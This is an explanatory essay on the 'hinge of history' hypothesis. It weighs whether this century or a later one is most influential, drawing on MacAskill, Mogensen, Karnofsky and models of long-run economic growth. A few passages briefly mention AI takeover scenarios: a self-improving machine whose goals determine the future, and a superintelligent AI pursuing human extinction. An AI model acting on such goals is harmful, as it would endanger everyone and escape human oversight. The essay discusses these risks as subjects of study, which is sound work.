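# Is this century or a later one the most hinge-like? The argument from technological feedback loops and the limits of physics

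## What it means to call an era the hinge of history

The hinge of history is a period in which people's actions have an unusually large effect on the long-run future. The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is such a period. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. The philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky have also endorsed the hypothesis, according to *Hinge of history*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time).

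Eras can be more or less hinge-like, so the dispute is about how this century compares with later ones. Some people think this century ranks higher because computing and artificial intelligence are changing society unusually fast, growth must slow when it meets physical limits, and whatever people have settled by then will last. Others favor a later century because they expect later generations to know more, have more powerful technologies and face larger choices.

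Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and for that reason he ranked the ethics of future generations above every other part of moral theory. He explained his view in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). After two centuries of scientific and technological discovery, he wrote, "the world has never changed as fast", and people will soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, he added that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, a failure on Earth would end the universe's only chance of a galaxy-wide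 civilization.

The philosopher MacAskill (2020) collects these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and remarks that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The Oxford talk contains one short argument, that a large asteroid, among other things, could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger falls once people have spread out. The fast change described in the 2011 passage means that a lot is happening, but it takes a further argument to show that what happens now will still matter in a million years.

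### MacAskill's definition of influence

MacAskill defines the influence of an era as the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. This gives a quantity to compare between eras, which words such as "important" and "critical" do not. His earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), presents the idea as a choice. If you could give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist in any century, to be used only for direct work, the century you would pick is the most influential one. A longtermist thinks that the value of an action depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future. Money does not carry across such spans of time, so his working unit is one megajoule of stored, usable energy, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

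Expected good is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill's example is someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of politics. That person was highly influential even though they didn't take that chance and so changed nothing.

The comparison uses the probabilities assigned by the person making it today. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of finding the right use for a unit of resources, worth 1 if you find it and 0 if you don't, and that some later person has an 80% chance. By your estimate, the unit is worth 0.6 if you use it and 0.8 if they do, so you should pass it on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 in value. Better options count in the same way as better judgement. If your best option is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of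 one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, their average is 1.25 and you should pass the unit on. If their chance of the better option is only 10%, the average drops to 0.65 and you should use the unit yourself.

Measuring influence per unit of resources separates what one person can do from how much happens in total. The twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have had more effect then. Strictly speaking, influence is a property of a person at a particular time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic has no access to whatever great opportunities the present holds, so the era's influence makes no difference to what that farmer can do.

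The restriction to direct spending excludes investment, which for MacAskill includes both financial saving and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. Without the restriction, the comparison would always favor earlier eras if savings reliably compound, because an earlier generation could invest, pass a larger sum to a later one and share the credit for what the later one does.

### Pivotal times and influential times

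A moment can matter enormously without being influential in this sense. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal, but it was not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into large amounts of expected good. Early humans may have been in a similar position. They could probably do more than people today to speed up technology, but nobody then could have seen that inventing things was a way to help people in the distant future.

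Influence therefore depends on both how much is at stake in a period and how well the people in it can understand and act on those stakes. A period can be high in one and low in the other. A later century with less at stake could still be more influential than this one if people are much better at predicting the results of their actions or at judging what is worth wanting. MacAskill's 2019 post lists past periods that look pivotal, including the age in which the major world religions formed and the drafting of the United States Constitution, but he doubts that people at the time knew enough to take advantage of them. He allows a possible exception for some of the American founders, such as John Adams, who thought that the new institutions would last for thousands of years and so had to begin right.

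### Why the definition takes this form

MacAskill chose his terms to fit a practical decision, which is whether someone who cares about the long run should spend resources now or save them. The case for saving is that if civilization may last billions of years, a delay of a few centuries loses almost none of that future, and the money grows in the meantime. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. Much of that growth would only match the growth of the world economy, but if the return is one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold.

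This argument fails if the present is influential enough, and the threshold depends on which of those two figures matters. If the good done depends on the absolute size of the fund, then, ignoring diminishing returns and the risk of losing the money, a unit spent today has to do 17,000 times as much good as a unit spent in 200 years, which is an extraordinary requirement. If it depends on the share of the world's resources that altruists control, a factor of seven is enough, which is fairly modest.

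The same reasoning applies on a scale of years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend money on making AI go well, distinguishes the probability that advanced AI arrives by a given date from the "leverage" of that scenario. Leverage here means the impact one can expect to have if the scenario happens.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, identifies several weak points in the definition, including how it treats survival. As MacAskill states it, the hypothesis is that people today are among the very most influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This wording assumes that humanity lasts, so anyone who knew the hypothesis was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, however, the hinge is the time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests saying instead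 that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which also changes the odds of living at a hinge.

The second problem he finds is with how MacAskill treats ignorance. The probabilities are supposed to be ours, yet MacAskill rates people in the past lower because of what they did not know. A reasonable fix is to use a past person's beliefs to work out what they would have done if they had tried to do the most good, then use our own beliefs to value the result.

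The border between direct spending and investment is harder to define. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, but MacAskill seems to treat shaping the values of a whole society, for instance through religious institutions, as direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources for distant benefits, everything a longtermist does would be investment, and there would be no question of when to spend. Mogensen also points out that the definition has two readings. Either an era is influential when direct spending does a lot of good, or it is influential when direct spending does a lot more good than investing would. A European in 1600 may have been bad at both direct spending and investing. Someone deciding whether to save needs to know how much the two differ in value, so the second reading fits MacAskill's purpose, although his historical comparisons mostly use the first.

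### Two older reasons to expect a hinge

The first reason is the time of perils, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens that could infect and kill everyone may soon add to the danger. It ends when people become wise enough to manage their technology, or when they live on enough planets that no single disaster can reach them all. MacAskill notes that this view supports a hinge only if three conditions hold. The risk must fall again, because a permanently high risk implies a short future with little in it to protect. It must not be even higher at some later date, or that date would be the better candidate. And people must be able to reduce the risk, since otherwise it gives them no influence.

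The other reason is value lock-in, in which a technology lets the people alive when it arrives preserve their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of the future. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, people build a machine that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine the future. In the 2019 post, MacAskill also gives a more general version, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this version, the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives of the next, whether through AI, genetics or advanced brainwashing. C. S. Lewis had described something close to this in *The Abolition of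 Man*, where he imagined one dominant age that throws off its ancestors' influence and fixes the character of its descendants. He supposed, for illustration, that it would be the hundredth century.

### Growth, loops, plateaus and lock-in

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each increase is larger than the last. Its doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in 35 years, grows about sevenfold in a century and about 400-million-fold in a thousand years. At 3.5%, MacAskill's figure for the world economy, it doubles in about 20 years. Explosive growth means that the world economy grows by more than about 30% a year, which would double it in less than three years.

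A feedback loop is a process in which the results of each round help cause the next. Compound interest is a simple example. In the technology-society loop, a technology changes how people think and act, and they in turn change the technology. In the research loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's self-improving machine is the extreme case. A loop can also slow down, if each round brings a smaller gain than the one before.

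If growth slows permanently, technology and output eventually reach a plateau, where they grow little because people have already made most of the feasible gains. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI research group Forethought, MacAskill describes an end point he calls technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it could and new inventions no longer upset existing arrangements.

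Path dependence means that earlier choices, which could easily have gone another way, have lasting effects on later outcomes. Lock-in is the strong form, in which an important feature of civilization becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought prefers the definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, by which a feature locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. Society may keep changing after that. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its government might look very different a thousand years later, but which country had come to dominate could still matter a great deal. Nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", so there is no sharp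 line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence.

A technological plateau does not by itself bring lock-in, because politics and values could keep changing after technology stopped advancing. Lock-in could also come before a plateau, if a sufficiently powerful government made its values permanent while technology was still advancing.

### Three claims of different strength

The strongest claim in the debate is that this century is the hinge, which requires it to be more influential than every later century. MacAskill shows how demanding this is by asking whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. He also considers a version limited to the next thousand years, on the ground that nobody can be sure of passing resources on much further than that. This century would still have to be more influential than each of the next nine.

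A weaker claim is that the hinge lies somewhere in the next few millennia. Parfit's "next few centuries" is closer to this than to any claim about the twenty-first century. MacAskill thinks the weaker claim may well be true, because civilization is still small, lives on one planet and is growing at a rate it cannot sustain. But those facts will probably hold for several more centuries, so they give little reason to single out this one. If the hinge is a hundred or a thousand years away, someone deciding what to do with money today has a reason to save it.

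The most modest claim is that this century is very important, though a later one could be more important. MacAskill replies that an altruist who accepts only this claim should still consider passing resources on to that later century. But the modest claim can also support a good deal of action now. If some things people do now have lasting effects that are good on average, there is reason to do them, whether or not this is the best century to act.

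MacAskill's position has changed since he first drew these distinctions. In 2019 he put the chance that the present is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and called the figure very unstable. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time", because investment in AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. In an essay for Forethought the same year, he wrote that he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how far apart the possible outcomes lie, to shrink by about a third this century. That would be a huge share for one century, but two thirds of the variance would remain, and a single later century could still remove more of it than this one.

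## The case for this century

On 8 August 2023, a forum user who signs as lincolnq posted a short version of the argument for this century in a comment on Mogensen's reply to MacAskill. No earlier technology, lincolnq wrote, had given society "such short feedback loops" as computing. Social media had shown that attitudes can change very quickly when anyone can publish widely and people find it hard to stop reading. But change would have to slow down dramatically once technology reached the limits of physics, which lincolnq expected within this century, and whatever people had settled on by then would have a great effect on the future. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

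1. Computing and AI give unusually short loops between technology and society.
2. Change this fast cannot last, because physical limits will slow it down, and will do so this century.
3. Whatever people settle before the slowdown will persist after it.
4. So people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people who live later.

### What each premise requires

Short feedback loops support the case for this century only if they are shorter now than in other centuries and people can use them to push society in a direction that lasts. A society that changes its mind every few years is easy to influence, but the next person can just as easily change it back. If the loops are no shorter than they were a hundred years ago, society will not move very far before the slowdown, and people today and their descendants will mostly live with what earlier generations settled. The hinge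 might then lie in the past. lincolnq mentions 1780 or so as a candidate, because there were far fewer people then, and someone who had seen how religions spread could have predicted that the printing press, industry and democracy would have huge effects.

The case for this century requires technological progress to slow down soon and stay slow. lincolnq had no doubt that the slowdown would come this century. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, estimates that at today's growth rates the physical limits are still thousands of years away, so they can limit growth before 2100 only if it first becomes much faster. Without a slowdown, people in 2300 will also live in a time of rapid change, with more powerful tools, and could overturn whatever this century had decided. The same would be true if progress slowed for only fifty years and then sped up again.

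The argument also needs a separate assumption, that what people settle this century will last. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes a passage from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* that compares society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but might at some point cool and set, or shatter first. If politics and values kept changing after technology stopped advancing, someone in 2500 could reopen any question that people had settled in 2100. That person would also have four more centuries of history to learn from, so there would be no reason to consider our century more hinge-like.

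Besides the three premises, the argument requires that people now can tell which of their decisions will last, since their influence depends on what they can knowingly do. lincolnq leaned towards the present partly because humanity might not survive the century. If we were certain to have another hundred years, lincolnq wrote, the future might look like the better candidate. The case therefore depends partly on the time of perils, as well as on technology and physics.

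### Fast growth and the space of inventions

MacAskill rejects the hinge hypothesis, but he regards rapid economic and technological progress as the strongest argument for it. Growth this fast cannot last, so the present differs from almost all of a long future. If that future depends on how people handle particular technologies, such as AI or very dangerous weapons, then a society that invents things faster is more likely to develop one of them.

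Suppose a thousand inventions remain to be made, and one of them, nobody knows which, will decide the long-run future. If people find them in random order, a century that produces 200 inventions has a 20% chance of including the decisive one, while a century after the slowdown that produces only two has a 0.2% chance. This version of the argument doesn't require predicting which technology will matter. But random order is a simplification, because some inventions depend on many others. If the decisive invention depended on most of the rest, it would arrive near the end.

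MacAskill also argues that someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should still see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present period of about 10,000 years, because growth cannot stay this high for longer. That is a high probability for a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years. But the period contains a hundred centuries, and dividing the 10% evenly among them would give this century 0.1%.

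MacAskill adds that fast growth may make altruists less effective. In a stable world, they can fund projects that will take 300 years to produce benefits, and many of the best ones will still be unfunded because most people care mainly about their own lifetimes. When technology changes quickly, nobody can plan that far ahead. A fixed sum of money could therefore do less good in a fast century than in a slow one, even if the fast century contains more decisive inventions.

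### Karnofsky's three outcomes

Karnofsky compares two charts of the same economic data. The chart that begins in 1950 shows the world economy growing by a few percent a year, which looks set to continue. On the chart that begins in 5000 BC, the line steepens until it is almost vertical. Growth of a few percent a year is normal to anyone alive today, but it has lasted for only a couple of hundred years out of thousands, and it cannot last much longer on that scale. He expects it to give way to stagnation, explosive growth or collapse.

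In stagnation, the economy approaches its maximum size, growth fades, and people turn to dividing up what they have. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, or even every week, and then runs into its limits. Karnofsky thinks this could happen if people developed a technology that could in effect copy human minds, such as sufficiently advanced AI. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills everyone or leaves civilization unable to regain today's growth.

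Karnofsky thinks science and technology have followed much the same course as the economy. *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* is a history of inventions and discoveries that begins four million years ago, and 553 of its 654 pages cover the period after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favor the recent past, but thinks the overall impression is accurate.

If growth fades over thousands of years, this will be one of roughly 80 centuries of fast growth, so it won't stand out within a special era. An explosion could make this the fastest-growing century ever by a wide margin, and a collapse could make it the last. The claim that *this* century is the hinge therefore depends on how likely an explosion or a collapse is before 2100. In *The Most Important Century*, the series on his blog Cold Takes that includes this essay, Karnofsky gave about a two-thirds chance that people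 would develop AI capable of transforming the world by 2100.

Karnofsky also considers someone who thinks that humanity will spread through the galaxy, but only after 500 or even 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, that delay is too short to see, and everyone alive today would still belong to a tiny group near the start of an enormous expansion. He concedes that this slower view is less urgent for the present generation.

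### The long-run history of growth rates

The plausibility of an explosion depends partly on how growth has behaved in the past. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models economic history as a few long periods, or growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate, using estimates of total world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked backwards from population figures.

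Hanson fitted two models to the data. In the simpler one, world output is the sum of several exponentially growing quantities, or modes, and the fastest-growing mode eventually outweighs the rest. His preferred model also allows one mode to replace another either suddenly or gradually.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the simple sum | Doubling time in the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
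| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The intermediate mode has no obvious historical meaning, and seems to be included only because the simple sum cannot otherwise produce a slow start to the industrial age. In the preferred model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, and he took 6.3 years to be the doubling time it was still moving towards.

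In his interpretation, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and changes the overall growth rate only once it is large. Science may be an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

If another growth mode appears and speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, although he called the evidence weak in the December 2000 version of his paper. There have been only two or three transitions to learn from. In the paper's preferred model, an industrial mode that lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did would have ended in 1976 or 1996, both before that revision. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he still expected a new mode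 within about a century, with the economy doubling every month or faster, but he granted that the data for the earliest eras were poor.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) treats the same history as a single long acceleration. In its model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. The simplest equation of this type is dN/dt = N²/C, where N might be the world's population and C is a constant. Its solution is N = C/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed date in the future. Each time the wait until T falls by half, N doubles, so N becomes infinite at T. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

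The acceleration in Roodman's account comes from technology, because everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one person can use a drill at a time. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Reinvesting four times as much then triples each input, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology did not improve, output would only double in the first generation, and the growth rate would not keep rising in this way.

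Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death, and fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median and contrasts it with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

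Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that the economy could deplete, the boom turned into a crash. His model lends some support to both explosion and collapse, but it cannot show which is more likely.

All this work depends on very rough numbers for the distant past. Roodman's series starts with an estimated four million people living on $400 a year each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Even with perfect records, comparisons of wealth across eras would depend on which goods people value. MacAskill points out that someone who cared most about eating dodo meat would think some people in the past were much richer than anyone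 today.

### Whether acceleration ended around 1960

World economic growth seems to have stopped accelerating in the last sixty years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses De Long's figures, lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, the one that ended in 1900 took 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. Roodman's figures show slightly faster recent growth, with a doubling between 2000 and 2019, but that is no faster than in the 1960s. According to *Historical economic growth trends*, a summary of the evidence by the research group AI Impacts, the long-run trend points to massive increases in growth over the coming century, but growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that trend.

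Roodman found the same thing when he fitted his model to the data up to a given date and used it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than smooth acceleration would produce. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions.

Population growth has slowed more clearly than output growth. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko argues that the hyperbolic curve fits only about three centuries of history. He finds that population followed a slower curve until about 1700, when its growth suddenly became roughly four times as fast, and he attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.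 This change looks more like one of Hanson's transitions than part of a single acceleration. Since 2000 population has dropped below the hyperbolic curve, and Yakovenko expects it to peak around 2030. That date calls for some caution, because his new formula puts a maximum where the old one went to infinity.

Growth in world output accelerated over thousands of years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a plausible explanation of both facts using a single theory of growth. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. Then, in the demographic transition, families had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people.

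*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, explains why growth did not speed up after 1880. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, an exponentially growing population can only keep growth steady. In the same models, growth accelerates again if more output once more leads to more people. AI could have this effect without a change in birth rates if the economy could use its extra output to build more machines that do research.

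Hanson would expect steady growth between transitions, so the last sixty years do not count against his model as they do against Roodman's. His model still raises a similar question, because if history moved in steps, as Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, one has to ask whether there could be another step.

So the slowdown since the 1960s does not rule out an explosion, but it weakens the claim that an explosion would just continue a trend. It also weakens the argument from physical limits. Growth has slowed because families are smaller and perhaps because new ideas are harder to find, while the economy is still far from those limits. If growth slows further for the same reasons, most possible inventions could remain undiscovered, and a later generation could resume the search and find the critical ones.

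### Living on one planet

Another argument that the present is unusual does not depend on how fast the economy is growing. Everyone now lives on one planet, but if humanity eventually settles other star systems, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in a civilization spread over many worlds.

MacAskill gives several reasons to think that this early period is influential. As Parfit said, one disaster could reach everyone. Civilization is also very small compared with what it might become, so a given amount of money or energy is a larger share of the total than it would be later. And one person can communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone else alive. Once people live around other stars, a message will take about four years to reach the nearest one and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Civilization was even smaller in 1600, but nobody then could communicate with the whole world. MacAskill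 thinks the argument, especially the point about size, should make people take the hinge hypothesis considerably more seriously.

He doubts that settling other planets would make humanity much safer. The chance that an asteroid collides with Earth is only about one in a hundred million a year, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometers across, and people might well survive an impact. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI that does not share human goals. For a superintelligent AI with the goal of killing everyone, doing so on two planets would be only slightly harder than on one.

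His larger objection is that the one-planet period could last a very long time. He regards the last 250 years of rapid progress as an anomaly, and notes that growth in the richest countries already seems to be slowing and that falling birth rates could slow it further. People may therefore stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then even longer within the solar system, where communication would still be easy because light crosses the whole asteroid belt in less than an hour. If people remain Earthbound for another 10,000 years, the same argument for being special applies to a hundred centuries.

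This reply depends on growth staying slow. If AI sets off the growth explosion Karnofsky describes, people or their machines could start sending spacecraft to other stars soon afterwards, and the period when one person can reach everyone else would be nearly over. The one-planet argument would then favor this century much more strongly than MacAskill allows.

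## The case for later eras

MacAskill makes what he calls an inductive argument, which extends a past trend into the future. He argues that influence has risen over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. People today know far more than their ancestors did, so they can do more good with the same resources. Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep growing, so the people who could inherit our resources should have more influence than we do.

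### Comparisons with 1600, 1920 and 1970

MacAskill thinks it is fairly clear that we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to pass money on to us rather than spend it on doing good. Nobody then knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano might wipe out humanity, and nobody could have done anything about it. Educated people still believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice and that a corpse would bleed in the presence of its murderer. MacAskill gives even more weight to their moral views. They thought slavery was natural, gave women and people of other races and religions a lower moral standing, and celebrated torture. Someone with those beliefs who tried to improve the world might well have paid for the persecution of heretics.

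MacAskill admits that the comparisons with 1920 and 1970 are less clear-cut, because people could already have known about some of the dangers of new technology. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible risks from AI. But MacAskill thinks there was little anyone could do about AI or engineered pathogens in those decades. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and reached a consensus on man-made climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Without that field, MacAskill doubts that a philanthropist would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other causes.

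The claim about opportunities is weaker for 1970 than for 1600. Influence is measured per unit of resources, and the first few people to work on a problem often achieve more each than those who join later. Someone who started a field of AI safety in 1970 might have shaped everything that followed, whereas a new researcher today joins many others.

As a check, MacAskill also compares how much good people in different eras could do for their contemporaries. Earlier eras were poorer and had more problems left to solve, but in the 1920s nobody had the technology to provide cheap lifesaving medicines to the world's poorest people. By the 1970s people did, and eradicating smallpox was extraordinarily good value. MacAskill doubts that anyone could have picked out such successes in advance, given how often foreign aid had failed. Later people may understand global health much better but have fewer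 opportunities as good as smallpox eradication, which can't be repeated.

He expects future people to be smarter and better informed than even the most brilliant people today, thanks to better education and nutrition, more powerful computers and perhaps technologies that enhance the brain. They will have plenty to find out, including how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, and how likely civilization would be to recover from a smaller one. We also have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or of how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right. An answer to any of these questions could change what a longtermist funds.

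### What better judgement is worth

MacAskill gives an example of two people, one with a 60% chance of choosing rightly and the other with an 80% chance. He values the second person's better judgement at 0.2 units, using the standard method for valuing information, which subtracts the expected value of the best decision without the information from the expected value of the best decision with it. Normally the same person would make both decisions. MacAskill applies the method to two people, and so treats handing money to a wiser successor like waiting until you know more yourself.

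The example assumes that the successor will get the chance to act. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the money arrives and the opportunity is still open, then passing the money on is worth 0.8*p*, which exceeds 0.6 only if *p* is above 75%.

The example also assumes that a wrong choice does no harm, but MacAskill warns that if we are mistaken enough about morality, even our best-intended efforts could be making things worse. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and passing the money on is worth (0.8 − 0.2)*p* = 0.6*p*. Waiting is then better whenever *p* is above one third. The case for waiting therefore depends on both how likely we are to make a mistake and how much damage it could do.

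### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen objects that MacAskill has not shown a trend. MacAskill mostly compares the influence of people in past eras with that of people today, and says little about how past eras compare with each other. Suppose influence stood at 5 in 1600, 2 in 1920, 3 in 1970 and 10 today. All three of MacAskill's comparisons would hold, even though influence fell between 1600 and 1920. We could infer little about the next century from a recent jump like this.

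Mogensen adds that we should start out doubting any claim that our era is more influential than every earlier one, for the same reason MacAskill doubts the hinge hypothesis. This point seems weaker, because if influence had been rising steadily, every generation would have been the most influential up to that point.

He also finds it surprising that later people could have more influence, since causes come before their effects. Earlier generations shaped the opportunities, abilities and goals of everyone alive today. We can count as more influential than they were only because MacAskill's definition leaves out investment, and much of what past people did for us might count as investment. The argument therefore depends on how MacAskill separates investment from direct spending.

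The line between direct spending and investment is hard to draw, as the case of recruiting altruists showed, and where it is drawn can change the result. For example, someone in 1600 might have been able to found a scientific society. Their influence may have been very large if founding it counts as direct spending, but it adds nothing to their influence if it counts as investment.

The comparison also depends on whose beliefs we use. Given what we know now, a midwife in 1600 could have saved many lives just by washing her hands. If influence is the good a person *could* do, she had plenty of it, though she didn't know it. Mistaken moral beliefs raise the same difficulty, because they make people less likely to choose the best option even though that option is still available.

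Mogensen's repair is to count what the midwife would have done if she had tried to do the most good, which explains why MacAskill ranks her low. But she might then have decided to invest, so we have to imagine her trying to do the most good *by direct spending*, which is an unnatural aim.

His last objection would apply even if MacAskill could establish the trend. Suppose a unit of direct spending did 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1920 and 20 today, and that at each date investing the unit did exactly as much good as spending it. Direct spending would have become twenty times as valuable, but it would never have been worse than investing, so the rise would give us no reason to invest now instead of spending.

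### What is left of the inductive argument

These objections weaken the case for a historical trend more than the conclusion about the future. Someone deciding what to do with money today can compare themselves with the people who might receive it later, without working out what a midwife in 1600 would have done. Their own beliefs are clearly the ones that count. If they think a successor will probably make better choices and still have important ones to make, they have a reason to wait, whether or not influence rose between 1600 and 1920.

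But this reason will not hold forever. MacAskill expects learning to slow down, and thinks it may already have been slowing for the last fifty years. Each generation that waits also has less of the future left to improve. At some point, further delay will do more harm than good. On this argument, the best time to act is after people have learned most of what they need to know, but before they have made the most important decisions. A later century can be the hinge only if some of those decisions have not been made by then.

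### Technologies after computing

lincolnq, whose comment on Mogensen's paper also set out the case for this century, gives several reasons to think that such decisions lie ahead. The first is that computing may be only the beginning. People who survive this era may go on to develop advanced biology, nanotechnology (machinery built on the scale of molecules), space settlement and perhaps even travel faster than light, although known physics appears to rule that out.

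Some of these technologies could change things that computing alone does not. Social media can change people's opinions, but advanced biology might let parents choose what their children will want. Tiny robots that could build factories from raw materials would let a small spacecraft start an industry around another star. In the earlier example, where one of a thousand undiscovered inventions decides the long-run future, we have no special reason to think that invention must be a computer.

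A more general argument is that most technological progress will come after advanced AI, because most thinking will happen then. Invention depends on how much people and machines think and how well. Even if the amount of thinking each year stops growing, people and machines can still find better ways to use it. If civilization lasts for millions of years, almost all of its thinking will happen long after the first superintelligent machine. It would then be surprising if nearly all progress came in the first few decades after that machine.

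This would follow if each hour of thinking produced about as much progress as the last. But suppose that machines do the same amount of thinking every century, and that each century's work uncovers half of the remaining inventions. Then 97% of them would be found within five centuries. If each *year* of machine thinking uncovered half of what remained, almost everything would be found within a decade. We can't tell which of these cases is right just from the fact that most thinking lies in the distant future.

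A later technology does not always make its period the better candidate for the hinge. Suppose that molecular machines arrive in 2200 and could change the world far more than AI, but that whoever controls AI in 2050 decides how people will use the machines. The machines would have larger effects than AI, but people in 2050 might still have more influence over what those effects are. A later technology leads to a later hinge only if it creates choices that earlier people have not already made or left to an institution that will make them predictably.

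### Settling other stars

The first settlement of other star systems is perhaps the clearest example of a choice that could matter more than any before it. *How to make the future better*, a companion to MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence, points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. People or their machines may eventually have to decide who gets them.

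In that essay, Forethought considers several ways of allocating stars. If the first to reach a star can keep it, the groups most powerful when settlement begins will end up with most of the galaxy. If governments auction the stars, the richest bidders will get most of them. A fairer system might avoid both results, but a mistake in its design could affect an enormous number of people for a very long time.

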